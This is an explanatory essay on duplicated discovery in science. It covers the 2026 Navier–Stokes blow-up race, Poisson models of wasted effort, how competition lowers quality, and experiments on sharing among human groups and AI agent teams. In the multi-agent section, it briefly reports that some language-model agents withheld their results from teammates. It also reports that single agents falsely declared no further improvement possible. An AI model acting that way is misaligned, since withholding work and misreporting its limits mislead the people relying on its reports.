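The difference in structural biology is modest on average. Projects in late-stage races made up 4.9 percent of the total and received about 7 percent of the citations, based on Hill and Stein's averages. The risk of being scooped is much greater for the most attractive problems. Clancy uses 10 percent a year as an illustrative risk for an important problem. At that rate, someone else would make the discovery within twenty years 88 percent of the time.

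Competition also affects the speed and quality of research. Teams studying the most contested proteins deposited their structures two months sooner than teams studying lower-priority ones, but their structures were of significantly lower quality, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). When two teams in a competitive field make the same discovery, both results may therefore be rushed, and a later team may have to improve on them.

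### Navier–Stokes

Quanta Magazine reported that in September 2026 two groups announced, twelve hours apart, that they had answered questions about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. A problem like this should attract several teams, and the case shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as the same discovery.

The Euler equations are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could *blow up*, meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The question has a *forced* version, in which a smooth outside force pushes the fluid, and an *unforced* version, in which the fluid moves on its own.

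Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced first. They had used AI models to extend an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed. Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, explained that the approach repeatedly adds small, rapid waves to an existing flow. The larger flow amplifies each set of waves until they dominate the flow, and the process then repeats on a finer scale.

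| Blow-up proved for | OpenAI | Buckmaster and Alpöge |
|---|---|---|
| Euler, forced | | September 2026 |
| Euler, unforced | September 2026 | November 2026, with Matei Coiculescu |
| Navier–Stokes, forced | September 2026 | |
| Navier–Stokes, unforced | | November 2026 |

The two Navier–Stokes results are different theorems. OpenAI's proof uses a vortex that spirals inward and stretches while a smooth force acts on it. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes another route for the November proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

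Both results settle the prize question, because its wording allows any smooth force, including none. But many experts had always pictured the problem without a force, and Scientific American reported in September that it was unclear whether OpenAI's method could work without one. The two results are therefore duplicates if we count answers to the question "Can the equations break down?", but not if we count theorems.

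The unforced Euler theorem appears twice in the table, but by November OpenAI's proof had been public for more than two months, so anyone working on the later proof could already read it. The later proof may still have been valuable as a new and more readable argument.

### Whether OpenAI's result was independent

Buckmaster and Alpöge had their forced Euler result by August 15. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, Buckmaster believes OpenAI learned of their progress and adopted the same approach. He says he was alarmed to hear that OpenAI's proof was "forced" because he knew of almost nobody else using smooth forcing. He had also been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and says the company did not answer when he asked whether it had trained the model on them. He says he has not seen OpenAI's proof, does not know whether the company used his data, and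 is not accusing anyone.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a different account. The company's researchers heard the rumour about two Millennium Prize problems on September 1, then gave separate groups of AI agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes question, including the two in the official prize description that allow a force. Nearly 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and had a proof by September 5.

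OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that the proofs differ significantly. At first it said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that OpenAI later said Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way. Those two months include the August breakthrough, but the project began earlier.

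The two sides also disagree about credit. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, pressed him to leave Alpöge off a paper. Bubeck denies this. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports his account of the calls, in which he says he was surprised to learn that the pair had solved the Euler problem and not Navier–Stokes.

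If that is true, the rumour that reached OpenAI can't have been very detailed. OpenAI also didn't need inside knowledge to try a forced version, because the prize description includes one. Neither point proves that OpenAI's result was independent, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell whether earlier drafts affected the model.

Even on OpenAI's account, though, the two efforts were not entirely separate, because the rumour prompted the company to start. OpenAI knew it might have a rival, but Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had been working for months before OpenAI began, did not know about its effort until early September. Hill and Stein's rule would count any two matching results as a race if both teams had finished before either published, regardless of any rumours that had passed between them.

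Tao wrote that the race forced Buckmaster and Alpöge to release their September results far earlier than planned, while they were still turning AI-written arguments into acceptable papers. In remarks quoted by Live Science, he also warned that mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour is enough to set off a huge AI effort on the same problem.

Hong and Walsh compared surveys of scientists taken about 30 years apart and found that secrecy had increased, especially in experimental biology. By 1998, only 13 percent of experimental biologists felt safe discussing their current research with everyone doing similar work. Fear of being scooped was the strongest influence on secrecy, but secrecy makes it harder to notice that two teams' projects overlap before both have done the work.

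## How much effort duplication wastes

When two teams make the same discovery, one of them could have worked on something else. Duplication therefore wastes about half of their combined effort, or less if the second result confirms the first or introduces a better method. Counts of duplicated discovery imply that science loses a few percent of its effort this way. Growth economists often assume that crowding slows research much more than that.

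### Blindfolded apple pickers

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men reaching into a tree with 1,000 apples. Each apple is a discovery, and each man is a research team that can't see what the others are reaching for. Some men grab the same apple, and many apples stay on the tree.

Let *μ* be the average number of teams per apple, which is 1 in Price's example. If everyone reaches at random, the number of hands on each apple follows a *Poisson distribution*, as does the number of raindrops that land on each paving stone in a light shower. The chance that nobody reaches for a particular apple is e^(−*μ*), so the teams find a fraction 1 − e^(−*μ*) of the apples. Dividing that fraction by *μ* gives the number of different apples per team, and the rest of the effort is duplication:

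wasted share = 1 − (1 − e^(−*μ*)) / *μ*

The chance that at least one other team pursues the same discovery as a given team is also 1 − e^(−*μ*). We can therefore calculate *μ* from a measured rate of duplication, then use *μ* to calculate the wasted share.

| Teams with company | *μ* | Wasted share | Speed-up if all of it went to equally good problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.025 | 1.3% | 1.01 |
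| 10% | 0.105 | 5% | 1.05 |
| 63% | 1 | 37% | 1.58 |

In the first row, 25 of every 1,000 teams make the same discovery as another team. Nearly all of them are in pairs, so 12 or 13 results are duplicates. In the last row, 1,000 teams make only 632 different discoveries.

The scoop rates of 2.5 to 2.9 percent in surveys and protein data count only the teams that lost, so the wasted share is closer to 2.5 percent than to 1.3 percent. In the Protein Data Bank, 3,279 projects took part in 1,611 races, which left 1,668 surplus results, or 2.5 percent of all projects. Avoiding them would speed up research by a factor of about 1.025. Including teams that were beaten before they deposited a structure could raise the wasted share to 8 percent and the speed-up to 1.09, but many of those teams salvaged part of their work.

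These speed-ups generously assume that every surplus team could move to an equally good problem. Teams often crowd onto a problem because it is better than the alternatives. Papers on uncontested proteins receive about two-thirds as many citations as papers on contested ones. If citations measured value, accounting for this difference would reduce the speed-up in the last row from 1.58 to 1.38, and the one for structural biology from 1.025 to 1.017. When there are as many teams as problems, perfect coordination would also mean working on every problem, including the bad ones.

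Researchers also have skills and equipment that suit some problems better than others. A team can redirect all its effort only if it hears about its rival before starting, which would require teams to share their plans.

### How well the model fits

Price compared his apple pickers with Merton's list of 264 multiple discoveries.

| Number of finders | Apples in Price's model | Discoveries on Merton's list |
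|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | fewer than 1 | 11 |

Merton's list leaves out discoveries with only one finder, so the comparison tests only how multiple discoveries divide into pairs, triples and larger groups. That limits it as evidence that *μ* is about 1, the value at which 37 percent of research effort would be duplication. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, a summary of his own papers, that a Poisson distribution can predict almost all the variation in Merton's list and in the older one by Ogburn and Thomas. He adds that both lists may greatly undercount multiple discoveries, particularly those with few finders.

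Missing pairs would make *μ* look too high. In a Poisson distribution, the number of triples divided by the number of pairs is *μ*/3, so Merton's 51 triples and 179 pairs imply a *μ* of about 0.85. If historians had overlooked half of the pairs but none of the triples, the true value would be about 0.43. The protein archive has far fewer gaps, and its races involved an average of 2.04 projects each, compared with the 2.39 expected if *μ* were 1.

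The last row of the table shows a different problem. The model predicts fewer than one discovery with six or more finders, but Merton found eleven. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same long tail in four datasets: Merton's list, Simonton's larger list of 1,434 cases, 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank, and a new set drawn from journal articles. Simonton got a good fit despite the long tail because pairs and triples make up most of the cases.

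To build the new set, Li and colleagues started with 12,564 highly cited papers that scored well on the *disruption index*. A paper scores highly if later papers cite it without citing its references, which suggests it has replaced them. The researchers treated papers that replaced the same earlier work as versions of one discovery. For example, Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 both reworked Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of mathematical proof. This test is loose because two papers can replace the same earlier work in different ways.

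The long tail suggests that some discoveries attract far more teams than others, as we would expect if teams don't choose entirely at random. This has a limited effect on the share of effort wasted. If two teams make the same discovery, half of their effort is surplus, and if ten teams make it, nine-tenths is. The wasted share is therefore between half and all of the share of teams whose discovery is also made by another team. If 5 percent of teams are in that position, between 2.5 and 5 percent of effort is wasted, however unevenly those teams are spread across discoveries.

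### What economists assume about crowding

Growth economists describe crowding with the stepping-on-toes exponent, *λ*. Doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress if *λ* is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.68 if *λ* is 0.75 and by 1.52 if *λ* is 0.6.

Charles Jones and John Williams used this idea in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (1998) and *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2000) to ask whether companies do too much research or too little. A company has little reason to care that its project may make a rival's redundant, which leads to too much research, or how much its discoveries help later inventors, which leads to too little. Jones and Williams concluded that companies typically do too little, even after allowing for duplication.

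Bloom and his co-authors, who found that ideas are getting harder to find, set *λ* to 1 in their main calculations and to 0.75 in a robustness check. Forecasts of AI research often use about 0.6, but one of the AI software models described earlier used 1.40, which would mean that researchers make each other more productive.

The range is so wide partly because growth data can't separate *λ* from *β*, the measure of how fast ideas get harder to find. In the semi-endogenous models, the two affect long-run growth only through their ratio. That ratio is about 0.32 for American productivity, which fits a *λ* of 1 with a *β* of 3.1, or a *λ* of 0.6 with a *β* of 1.9. When more researchers produce the same growth, economists can't tell from the growth data whether the researchers are duplicating each other's work or working on harder problems.

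A sudden change in the number of researchers could separate the two, but such changes rarely happen by accident. People move into a field when it becomes promising, so discoveries would have increased even without them, and the estimate of *λ* comes out too high.

Other estimates compare companies' research spending with their patents. The economist Samuel Kortum noted in 1993 that, in these estimates, a 1% increase in spending went with a 0.1% to 0.6% increase in patents. The estimates mainly measure how quickly one company runs out of good projects as it spends more. If two companies unknowingly make the same invention, the loss depends on their combined effort, so comparing each company's own spending and patents can easily miss it.

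### Why counted duplication implies a higher exponent

The apple model has its own value of *λ*. An extra team adds a discovery only if it reaches for an apple that nobody else has chosen, which has a probability of e^(−*μ*). The average team contributes (1 − e^(−*μ*))/*μ* discoveries. Dividing the first by the second gives:

*λ* = *μ* / (e^*μ* − 1)

*λ* is also the share of discoveries that have exactly one finder. If 10 percent of discoveries are made more than once, *λ* is 0.9. This remains true when some discoveries attract more teams than others, provided that extra teams spread out in the same proportions as the existing ones.

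| *λ* | *μ* | Teams with company | Discoveries made more than once | Wasted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.025 | 2.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 42% | 25% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 61% | 40% | 35% |

The protein races, with winners included, imply a *λ* of about 0.98. For duplication alone to explain a *λ* of 0.6, three in five teams would need to be working on the same problem as another team. If they were, eliminating duplication could speed up research by a factor of up to 1.55, compared with 1.025 from the protein data. The possible speed-up therefore depends heavily on what causes a low *λ*.

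Unseen duplication is one possible cause. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, note that researchers have lacked a systematic way to find simultaneous discoveries, and show that the disruption index can hide them. If one of two matching papers cites the other, the citing paper's score can fall from the highest possible value to the lowest, because later papers that cite both count as citing that paper and one of its references. Li and his co-authors selected papers by that index, so they may have missed many pairs.

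Kim and colleagues developed an alternative using citations among more than 55 million papers. For each paper, a computer learns two sets of numbers, one representing the earlier work the paper builds on and the other representing the later work that builds on it. Two papers are likely to be twins if the later work that builds on them is very similar. The researchers examined the ten papers on which the old and new measures disagreed most, and all ten were part of either a simultaneous discovery or a single discovery that its authors had split between two papers. The method can find missing pairs, but the researchers don't estimate how common those pairs are.

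Unseen duplicates would have to be very common to produce a *λ* of 0.6, which requires 40 percent of discoveries to have more than one finder. In the protein archive, 2.5 percent did. Even the rough 8 percent scoop rate, which includes teams beaten before deposit, implies a *λ* of about 0.92. Most fields probably have fewer exact duplicates than structural biology. Sharing plans early could still prevent much of the unseen duplication that exists.

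Steps that must happen in order can also produce a low *λ* without any duplication. Suppose a third of a project's time goes to steps that extra people can't shorten, such as waiting for cells to grow. Doubling the team would halve the other two-thirds, so the project would finish 1.5 times as fast, which corresponds to a *λ* of just under 0.6. A field can avoid this limit by giving the extra people separate projects, unless those projects depend on each other's results. Better communication removes any wait to hear about a completed step, but it doesn't shorten the step itself.

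Extra researchers may also be less suited to the work. If a field doubled in size and the newcomers were about half as productive as the existing researchers, progress would rise by about 52 percent, the same increase as with a *λ* of 0.6. Bloom and his co-authors partly allow for this by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so a less productive researcher on lower pay counts as less than one researcher. Faster publication would do little for researchers who lack the talent or training to use the published results.

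Larger groups also spend more time on coordination. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to keep each other informed, and twenty people form 190. For coordination alone to lower *λ* to 0.6, researchers would have to lose about a quarter of their productive time to it each time the field doubled. AI could take over some of this work by writing updates and passing on only the relevant ones. People would still have to agree on what to do and settle disputes over shared equipment.

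All of these probably contribute, and the true *λ* for research may be higher than 0.6. In either case, a forecast that assumes a low *λ* is poor evidence that duplication is common. The direct counts are better evidence, and they put the wasted share at a few percent. An AI system that told every team about every other project could recover that share and some of the time spent on coordination, but most of the gap between 0.98 and 0.6 would remain.

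### What a second result is worth

If two independent teams get the same answer, others have more reason to believe it. The apple model leaves out this benefit because it treats a second result as worthless. Suppose one result in five is wrong, and two teams that are both wrong give the same wrong answer a quarter of the time. When two teams agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 1.5 percent. Teams with the same method and assumptions are more likely to share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

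Journals and readers still value the second result. Protein projects that finish second are nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top journal, according to Kellogg Insight, but they get about four-fifths as many citations as the winners. If a result's usefulness were proportional to its citations, a wasted share of 2.5 percent would shrink to 0.5 percent. But scientists may cite both papers just to be fair, so a second result is probably worth less than its citations suggest. A field could also confirm results by choosing which ones to repeat, instead of relying on accidental duplicates.

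A second team working on the same problem may succeed if the first fails. If each team has an independent 50 percent chance of solving it, adding the second raises the chance of a solution from 50 to 75 percent. The second team could have had a 50 percent chance on a different problem, so joining the first is better only if the shared problem is more than twice as valuable. If each team's chance is 10 percent, the second adds 9 percentage points, compared with 10 on a different problem. Duplication therefore wastes very little effort when each team is unlikely to succeed.

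Most discoveries have little of this insurance. Clancy estimates that if a team gives up on a typical discovery, probably nobody else will make it within twenty years. The most famous discoveries may be safer. Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling also proposed a double helix for DNA in 1953, and Li and colleagues argue that science would still have advanced if Franklin and Gosling's version had prevailed over Watson and Crick's.

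Teams that reach the same result in different ways can each open up new research. Turing and Church reached the same result, Turing with an imaginary machine that follows simple instructions and Church with a notation called the lambda calculus. Computer scientists still use Turing's machine to study what computers can do, and the lambda calculus became a foundation for a family of programming languages. A duplicate-detection system that stopped either man in 1935 would have saved perhaps a year of work but lost an approach that later researchers relied on.

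Isolation can also lead researchers to different subjects. Clancy cites work by Borjas and Doran on Soviet mathematics, where Andrei Kolmogorov built up a school at Moscow State University over four decades. His student Vladimir Arnold solved a famous problem set by David Hilbert and founded a new branch of geometry. American mathematicians did far less in these areas than their numbers would suggest. If they had followed every Soviet result as it appeared, they might have learned these subjects sooner, but more of them might also have worked on the same things as Soviet mathematicians.

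### When racing brings a result forward

Two teams may also make a discovery sooner than one would, but how much sooner depends on the kind of work. If the discovery takes 24 months of steady labour and involves no luck, two teams that start together will both finish in month 24, so the second team doesn't speed it up.

Now suppose success depends entirely on luck, and past work brings a team no closer to it, as in the early economic models of patent races described in *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025). If one team would take 24 months on average, two teams would produce the first success in 12 months on average. Together they would use 24 team-months, the same as one team working alone. The duplication would waste no effort, provided that the losing team stopped as soon as the other succeeded.

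Publication lag determines how long a team keeps working on a problem that another team has already solved. If the team learns of the result 12 months later, it may waste up to 12 months of work. Instant publication would be most useful here, because it would keep the benefit of parallel searching and remove most of the wasted work.

Most research lies somewhere between these extremes. If each team's finishing time is equally likely to fall anywhere between 18 and 30 months, the average is 24 months for one team and 22 for the faster of two. Adding a second team therefore saves two months on average, for almost twice the effort. That could be worthwhile for a vaccine, but seldom for a minor result.

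### How racing affects quality

A team that fears a rival may also rush its work. In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist can improve a project by letting it mature, but each extra month increases the risk that someone else will publish first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so scientists rush them most. The model therefore predicts that the most important questions get the lowest-quality work.

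Structural biology allows a test because the Protein Data Bank records objective measures of a structure's quality, such as resolution, the smallest distance between layers of a crystal that the data can distinguish. Proteins near the top of Hill and Stein's range of predicted citations were 60 percent more likely to be in a race than those near the bottom. Teams finished the structures of these high-ranked proteins more than two months sooner, but their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a structure from the middle of the field to about the bottom quarter.

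Competition seems to explain much of the lower quality of important proteins' structures, though these proteins may also be harder to solve. Hill and Stein found a similar drop in quality after adjusting for complexity. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, which receive federal money to map a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. Only about 20 percent of these groups' structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of other scientists'. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the quality of the groups' structures should have fallen just as much for important proteins, but it fell less.

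Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields, randomly varying how competitive a hypothetical project seemed. Researchers who believed a project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. The survey recorded only what people said they would do, but its results agree with the protein data.

Later teams usually recover most of the lost quality by depositing a better structure of the same protein, but that nearly always requires a new experiment. Assuming an estimated cost of $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein calculate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on such improvements since the archive opened in 1971. A wider range of cost assumptions gives a total between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

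At the same price, the 1,668 surplus structures from 1999 to 2017 cost only about $200 million. The periods differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that fear of duplication has cost structural biology several times more than duplication itself. The later structures don't count as duplicates here because they are of higher quality than the first ones, so the wasted share excludes their cost.

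Telling teams about each other could reduce rushing or increase it. A team that discovers a rival and decides to race would probably cut more corners, as the survey experiment suggests. But structural biologists greatly overestimate the danger of being scooped. Most teams would learn that nobody else was working on their protein, and could take the extra two months to do the work properly.

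## What immediate sharing does to groups of people and AI agents

Sharing results sooner may also reduce the variety of approaches that researchers try. In the TopCoder contest, programmers who saw each other's solutions from the start tried fewer approaches than those who worked in secret. Philosophers have studied this loss of variety with mathematical models, and social scientists have studied it in groups of people. Since 2025, computer scientists have run similar experiments on groups of AI agents.

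### When everyone adopts the first good answer

In 1954 a study of stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria, and most ulcer researchers turned to stomach acid. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium causes most ulcers. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman suggests that the field might have done better if fewer researchers had known about the 1954 result, because more would have kept looking for bacteria.

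Zollman's models, which he first published in 2007, have a group of scientists choose between an old method and a new one. They know how often the old method succeeds, but not that the new one is slightly better, and each scientist starts with a random opinion of the new one. In every round, those who think the new method is better try it, and the rest use the old one and learn nothing from it. They all then revise their opinions using their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. If unlucky results lead everyone to believe that the new method is worse, nobody tries it again, and the group stays wrong permanently.

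When everyone sees every result, an unlucky run of results discourages the whole group at once. When scientists are arranged in a ring and hear only from their two neighbors, some don't see those results and carry on, and their later results can correct the mistake. In Zollman's simulations, scientists in a ring reached the right answer more often, but fully connected groups settled on an answer faster.

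*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated these simulations with a wider range of values and found that the ring does better only when learning is hard, meaning that the group is small, each scientist collects little data and the two methods barely differ. Otherwise, the fully connected group is just as reliable and still faster.

A small difference between two methods is hard to detect. Suppose the old method works 50 percent of the time, the new one works 50.1 percent of the time, and a scientist tries the new method 1,000 times. On average, it will produce one more success than the old method would, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 16, so misleading results are common. If the new method worked 60 percent of the time, it would produce 100 extra successes on average, and chance would be very unlikely to hide the difference.

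The danger is therefore greatest in small fields where tests are expensive and effects are slight. Large fields are safer because somebody will probably keep testing an unpopular idea.

### Groups of people

People can also miss a good solution when they all copy a decent one. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Derex and Boyd had groups of six people play a computer game in which they combined ingredients to make a remedy for a virtual disease. Players could improve the remedy in two separate ways, and the best remedies combined products of both.

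In Derex and Boyd's game, groups of players developed remedies along two lines that could be combined. In some groups, everyone could learn from everyone else. Players copied whoever was ahead, so the whole group ended up pursuing the same line. In other groups, each player could learn from only some of the others at a time. These groups produced more varied remedies, and some combined the two lines, which no fully connected group did. Derex and Boyd designed the game to reward variety, and their results don't show how many research problems have the same structure.

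*How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) describes an experiment in which groups of three looked for the shortest route through a set of cities over a series of rounds. Depending on their group, members saw each other's routes in every round, in every third round, or never.

Constant sharing improved the average route but made a group less likely to find the shortest one. Groups that shared every third round had an average about as good as with constant sharing, and they found the shortest route about as often as people working alone. They improved most when they saw each other's routes after working separately for a while.

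A field can use the best result that anyone finds, so its best result usually matters more than its average. On that measure, some isolation helped in both experiments. But in *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments with groups of 16 and found that networks that spread information quickly did better than slow ones, even on a problem where the researchers had expected slow ones to do better.

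### Agents that read each other's papers

The AgentRxiv experiments come close to the weak version of sharing, in which teams exchange only finished work. Schmidgall and Moor set up an automated laboratory, a group of AI agents with roles such as doctoral student and software engineer. The agents looked for better ways to prompt a small model, GPT-4o mini, to solve the 500 problems in the MATH-500 mathematics test. With no special prompting, the model got 70.2 percent right.

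The laboratory wrote 40 papers in a row, reading five of its own earlier papers and five by human researchers before each one. Its best method reached 78.2 percent. When Schmidgall and Moor took away the laboratory's earlier papers, it gained little after the first ten papers and levelled off at just under 74 percent.

That difference shows the value of memory more than of communication, because the laboratory had lost access to its own results. Human teams remember their own earlier work even when they can't see anyone else's.

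In a second experiment, three laboratories worked at the same time, and each could read the others' papers as soon as they were finished. Their best method reached 79.8 percent. They produced 120 papers for about $280, while the single laboratory produced 40 for $92.

These records partly reflect luck, because Schmidgall and Moor picked the best method by its score on the same 500 problems they used to report the result. The highest of 120 scores also tends to owe more to luck than the highest of 40. Averages give a fairer comparison. The three sharing laboratories averaged 78.7 percent and three more laboratories that worked alone averaged 77.4 percent, a difference of six or seven problems out of 500.

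Sharing had a larger effect on speed. The three laboratories reached 76.2 percent after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. This probably means seven papers each, since the graph of their progress seems to stop at 40 papers, the number each laboratory wrote. If so, they wrote about 21 papers in total, so their combined effort was barely lower than the single laboratory's. But at the average pace of each set-up, elapsed time fell from about 29 hours to between nine and ten.

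Some of that saving would have occurred without sharing, because the fastest of three isolated laboratories usually beats a typical one. To measure the effect of sharing, we need to compare a communicating team with the best of an equal number of isolated agents.

### Agents that share work in progress

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. Their agents were copies of one model and shared a log, where they recorded their work as they went, including failures and half-finished ideas. The first task was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 puzzle games that come without instructions and have six to ten levels each. Newer models solve these games easily, so the researchers used an older one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which finished fewer than 1 percent of them when working alone.

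| Agents | Games finished by the best of the isolated agents | Games finished by the sharing team | Isolated agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

Isolated agents needed 4.9 times as much computing to match the team of five, measured by the amount of text the agents produced. Most of the gains came from a few games. In one of them, 65 percent of the teams of five reached the end, but none of 64 isolated agents did.

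Such large gains are possible because an agent must solve each level to reach the next. Suppose a game has six levels and an agent has a 50 percent chance of solving each one. An isolated agent will solve all six 1.6 percent of the time, and at least one of five isolated agents will do so 7.6 percent of the time. If the five share every solution, only one of them needs to solve each level, and the team will finish 83 percent of the time. It would take about 110 isolated agents to have the same chance that at least one finishes.

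Research has a similar structure when a result depends on several uncertain steps and a team that gets past one can tell the other teams how. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) works out which other problems benefit from sharing. Sharing helps little with guessing a password, because a wrong guess gives no information about the remaining ones. It doesn't help at all with a chain of experiments that each take a fixed time, because more information doesn't shorten them.

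Sharing helps most when one finding rules out many possibilities at once. If a team is trying to work out which four of 16 possible forces act on an object, evidence against one force eliminates every combination that contains it. Under Zheng and colleagues' formula, the number of wrong ideas in a group of 40 agents would start to shrink once each agent heard from only about five others. Simple rule-based agents behaved much as the formula predicted, but agents built on language models often did not. The language-model agents tended to herd, and some didn't share their results.

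Park and colleagues also tried longer tasks. In one, a team of four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had 96 hours to write the smallest program that could read handwritten digits with 99.4 percent accuracy. The team got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human solution and 3,160 for the best of four isolated agents.

The team's four agents started with different designs. When one produced a promising design, the other three adopted it within ten minutes, which is the behaviour that worried Zollman. This worked well here because each agent then improved a different part. The final program also used a version that one agent had kept developing after it had fallen behind. The instructions had encouraged this variety by telling agents to start with distinct approaches, switch only when another was clearly better, and keep at least one difference after switching.

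Teams of communicating agents did worse than isolated agents when each agent had little computing power to use, because the teams used some of it to read and write messages. On a set of programming tasks that gave no reliable score while the agents worked, two communicating agents did no better than two isolated ones. Many scientific questions are similar, since it can take years to learn whether an idea was right.

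### Results without discussion

A shared list of results may not be enough. *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a system of nine agents that organise themselves into teams, criticise each other's proposals and record every success and failure. On one task, training a small language model, the system needed 34 experiments to reach a score that a single agent reached after 65.

The researchers then removed parts of the system. In one version, the agents could see each other's results but couldn't comment on results or proposals. In another, they couldn't see each other's work at all.

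| Task and measure | Full system | Results shared, no discussion | Full isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a drug blocks a channel in the heart (accuracy score) | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
| Predicting communication between cells (odds ratio) | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins (correlation) | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Training a small language model (error, lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 |

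The isolated agents did worse than the full system on all four tasks. They did much worse on cell communication but only modestly worse on the language model, where they made about 72 percent of the full system's improvement. On the two drug tasks, agents that shared results without discussing them did even worse than the isolated agents.

This may be because they all built on the current best result with nobody to point out its weaknesses. Chance could also explain some of the differences, since Gao and colleagues give no margins of error for these comparisons. The full system's discussions also made it use more computing than a single agent would, though both ran the same number of experiments.

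None of these multiples can serve as an estimate for human science, because they compare sharing with complete isolation. Human researchers already read papers and preprints, go to conferences and talk to each other.

### How shared work makes agents alike

AI agents' solutions can become more alike after the agents read each other's work only once. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) gave 11 optimisation problems to teams of language models. Some teams consisted of copies of one model, and others combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers represented each solution as a set of numbers and measured how far apart the solutions were. After the models read each other's complete solutions once, the average distance fell by 27 percent.

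On a quality scale from 0 to 1, teams of identical models gained 0.01 to 0.05 from reading each other's solutions. Mixed teams lost 0.02 to 0.08, because they had started with more varied ideas. When one model had to combine several proposals, it usually copied the best one, and it did so at least 80 percent of the time on five of the seven tasks where Ann and colleagues checked. The agents therefore rarely made the kind of combination that won Derex and Boyd's game.

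Criticism worked better when the fault was easy to find. In one problem, agents had to pack valuable items without exceeding a weight limit, and a critic could suggest removing something heavy. All ten mixed teams that debated their answers produced a valid packing, as did two of the ten same-model teams. On a number puzzle where mistakes were hard to locate, none of the ten mixed teams produced a valid answer, while six of the same-model teams did.

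These teams worked for only a few rounds. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that over longer periods, teams of agents stop improving. Isolated agents stop too, so sharing can't be the whole explanation. The researchers blame the agents' growing record of past attempts. On one programming problem, a team's typical edit shrank from about 150 lines to 30 as the record grew. On another, single agents spent two-thirds of their budget on turns that produced nothing, nearly always because they had declared that no further improvement was possible. One such agent declared this when its program took 1,710 processor cycles to run. In a separate run on the same problem, the researchers erased a team's record from time to time, and the team got its program down to 1,077 cycles.

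To test the explanation, Tan and colleagues took agents that had stopped improving and either let them continue or erased everything except their best solution.

| Set-up | Improvement after continuing | Improvement after erasing the record |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four isolated agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Four sharing agents | 1.4% | 9.2% |

Erasing the record also cost little more than half as much, because the agents had less to reread. The team's 9.2 percent is uncertain because it averages three runs that varied widely.

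All four sharing agents tried bigger changes after restarting than before, even though they restarted from the same solution, which Derex and Boyd's result might suggest would limit them. In one run, a fresh agent tried a radical change, which it could attempt only because it was free of the old record. The change made the program slower at first and succeeded only when the agent added a small trick from another agent. Together, the change and the trick produced the largest single improvement of that round.

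Bernstein, Shore and Lazer had seen something similar in people. When participants could save and reload their own best routes, the average route improved but people explored less, much as they did under constant sharing. Researchers can get stuck on their own old solutions as well as on their colleagues'.

### Why copies of one model repeat each other

Human teams differ in training, taste and equipment, so they often choose different approaches to the same problem. Copies of one model have the same training, so if they also get the same instructions, they are likely to choose the same approach.

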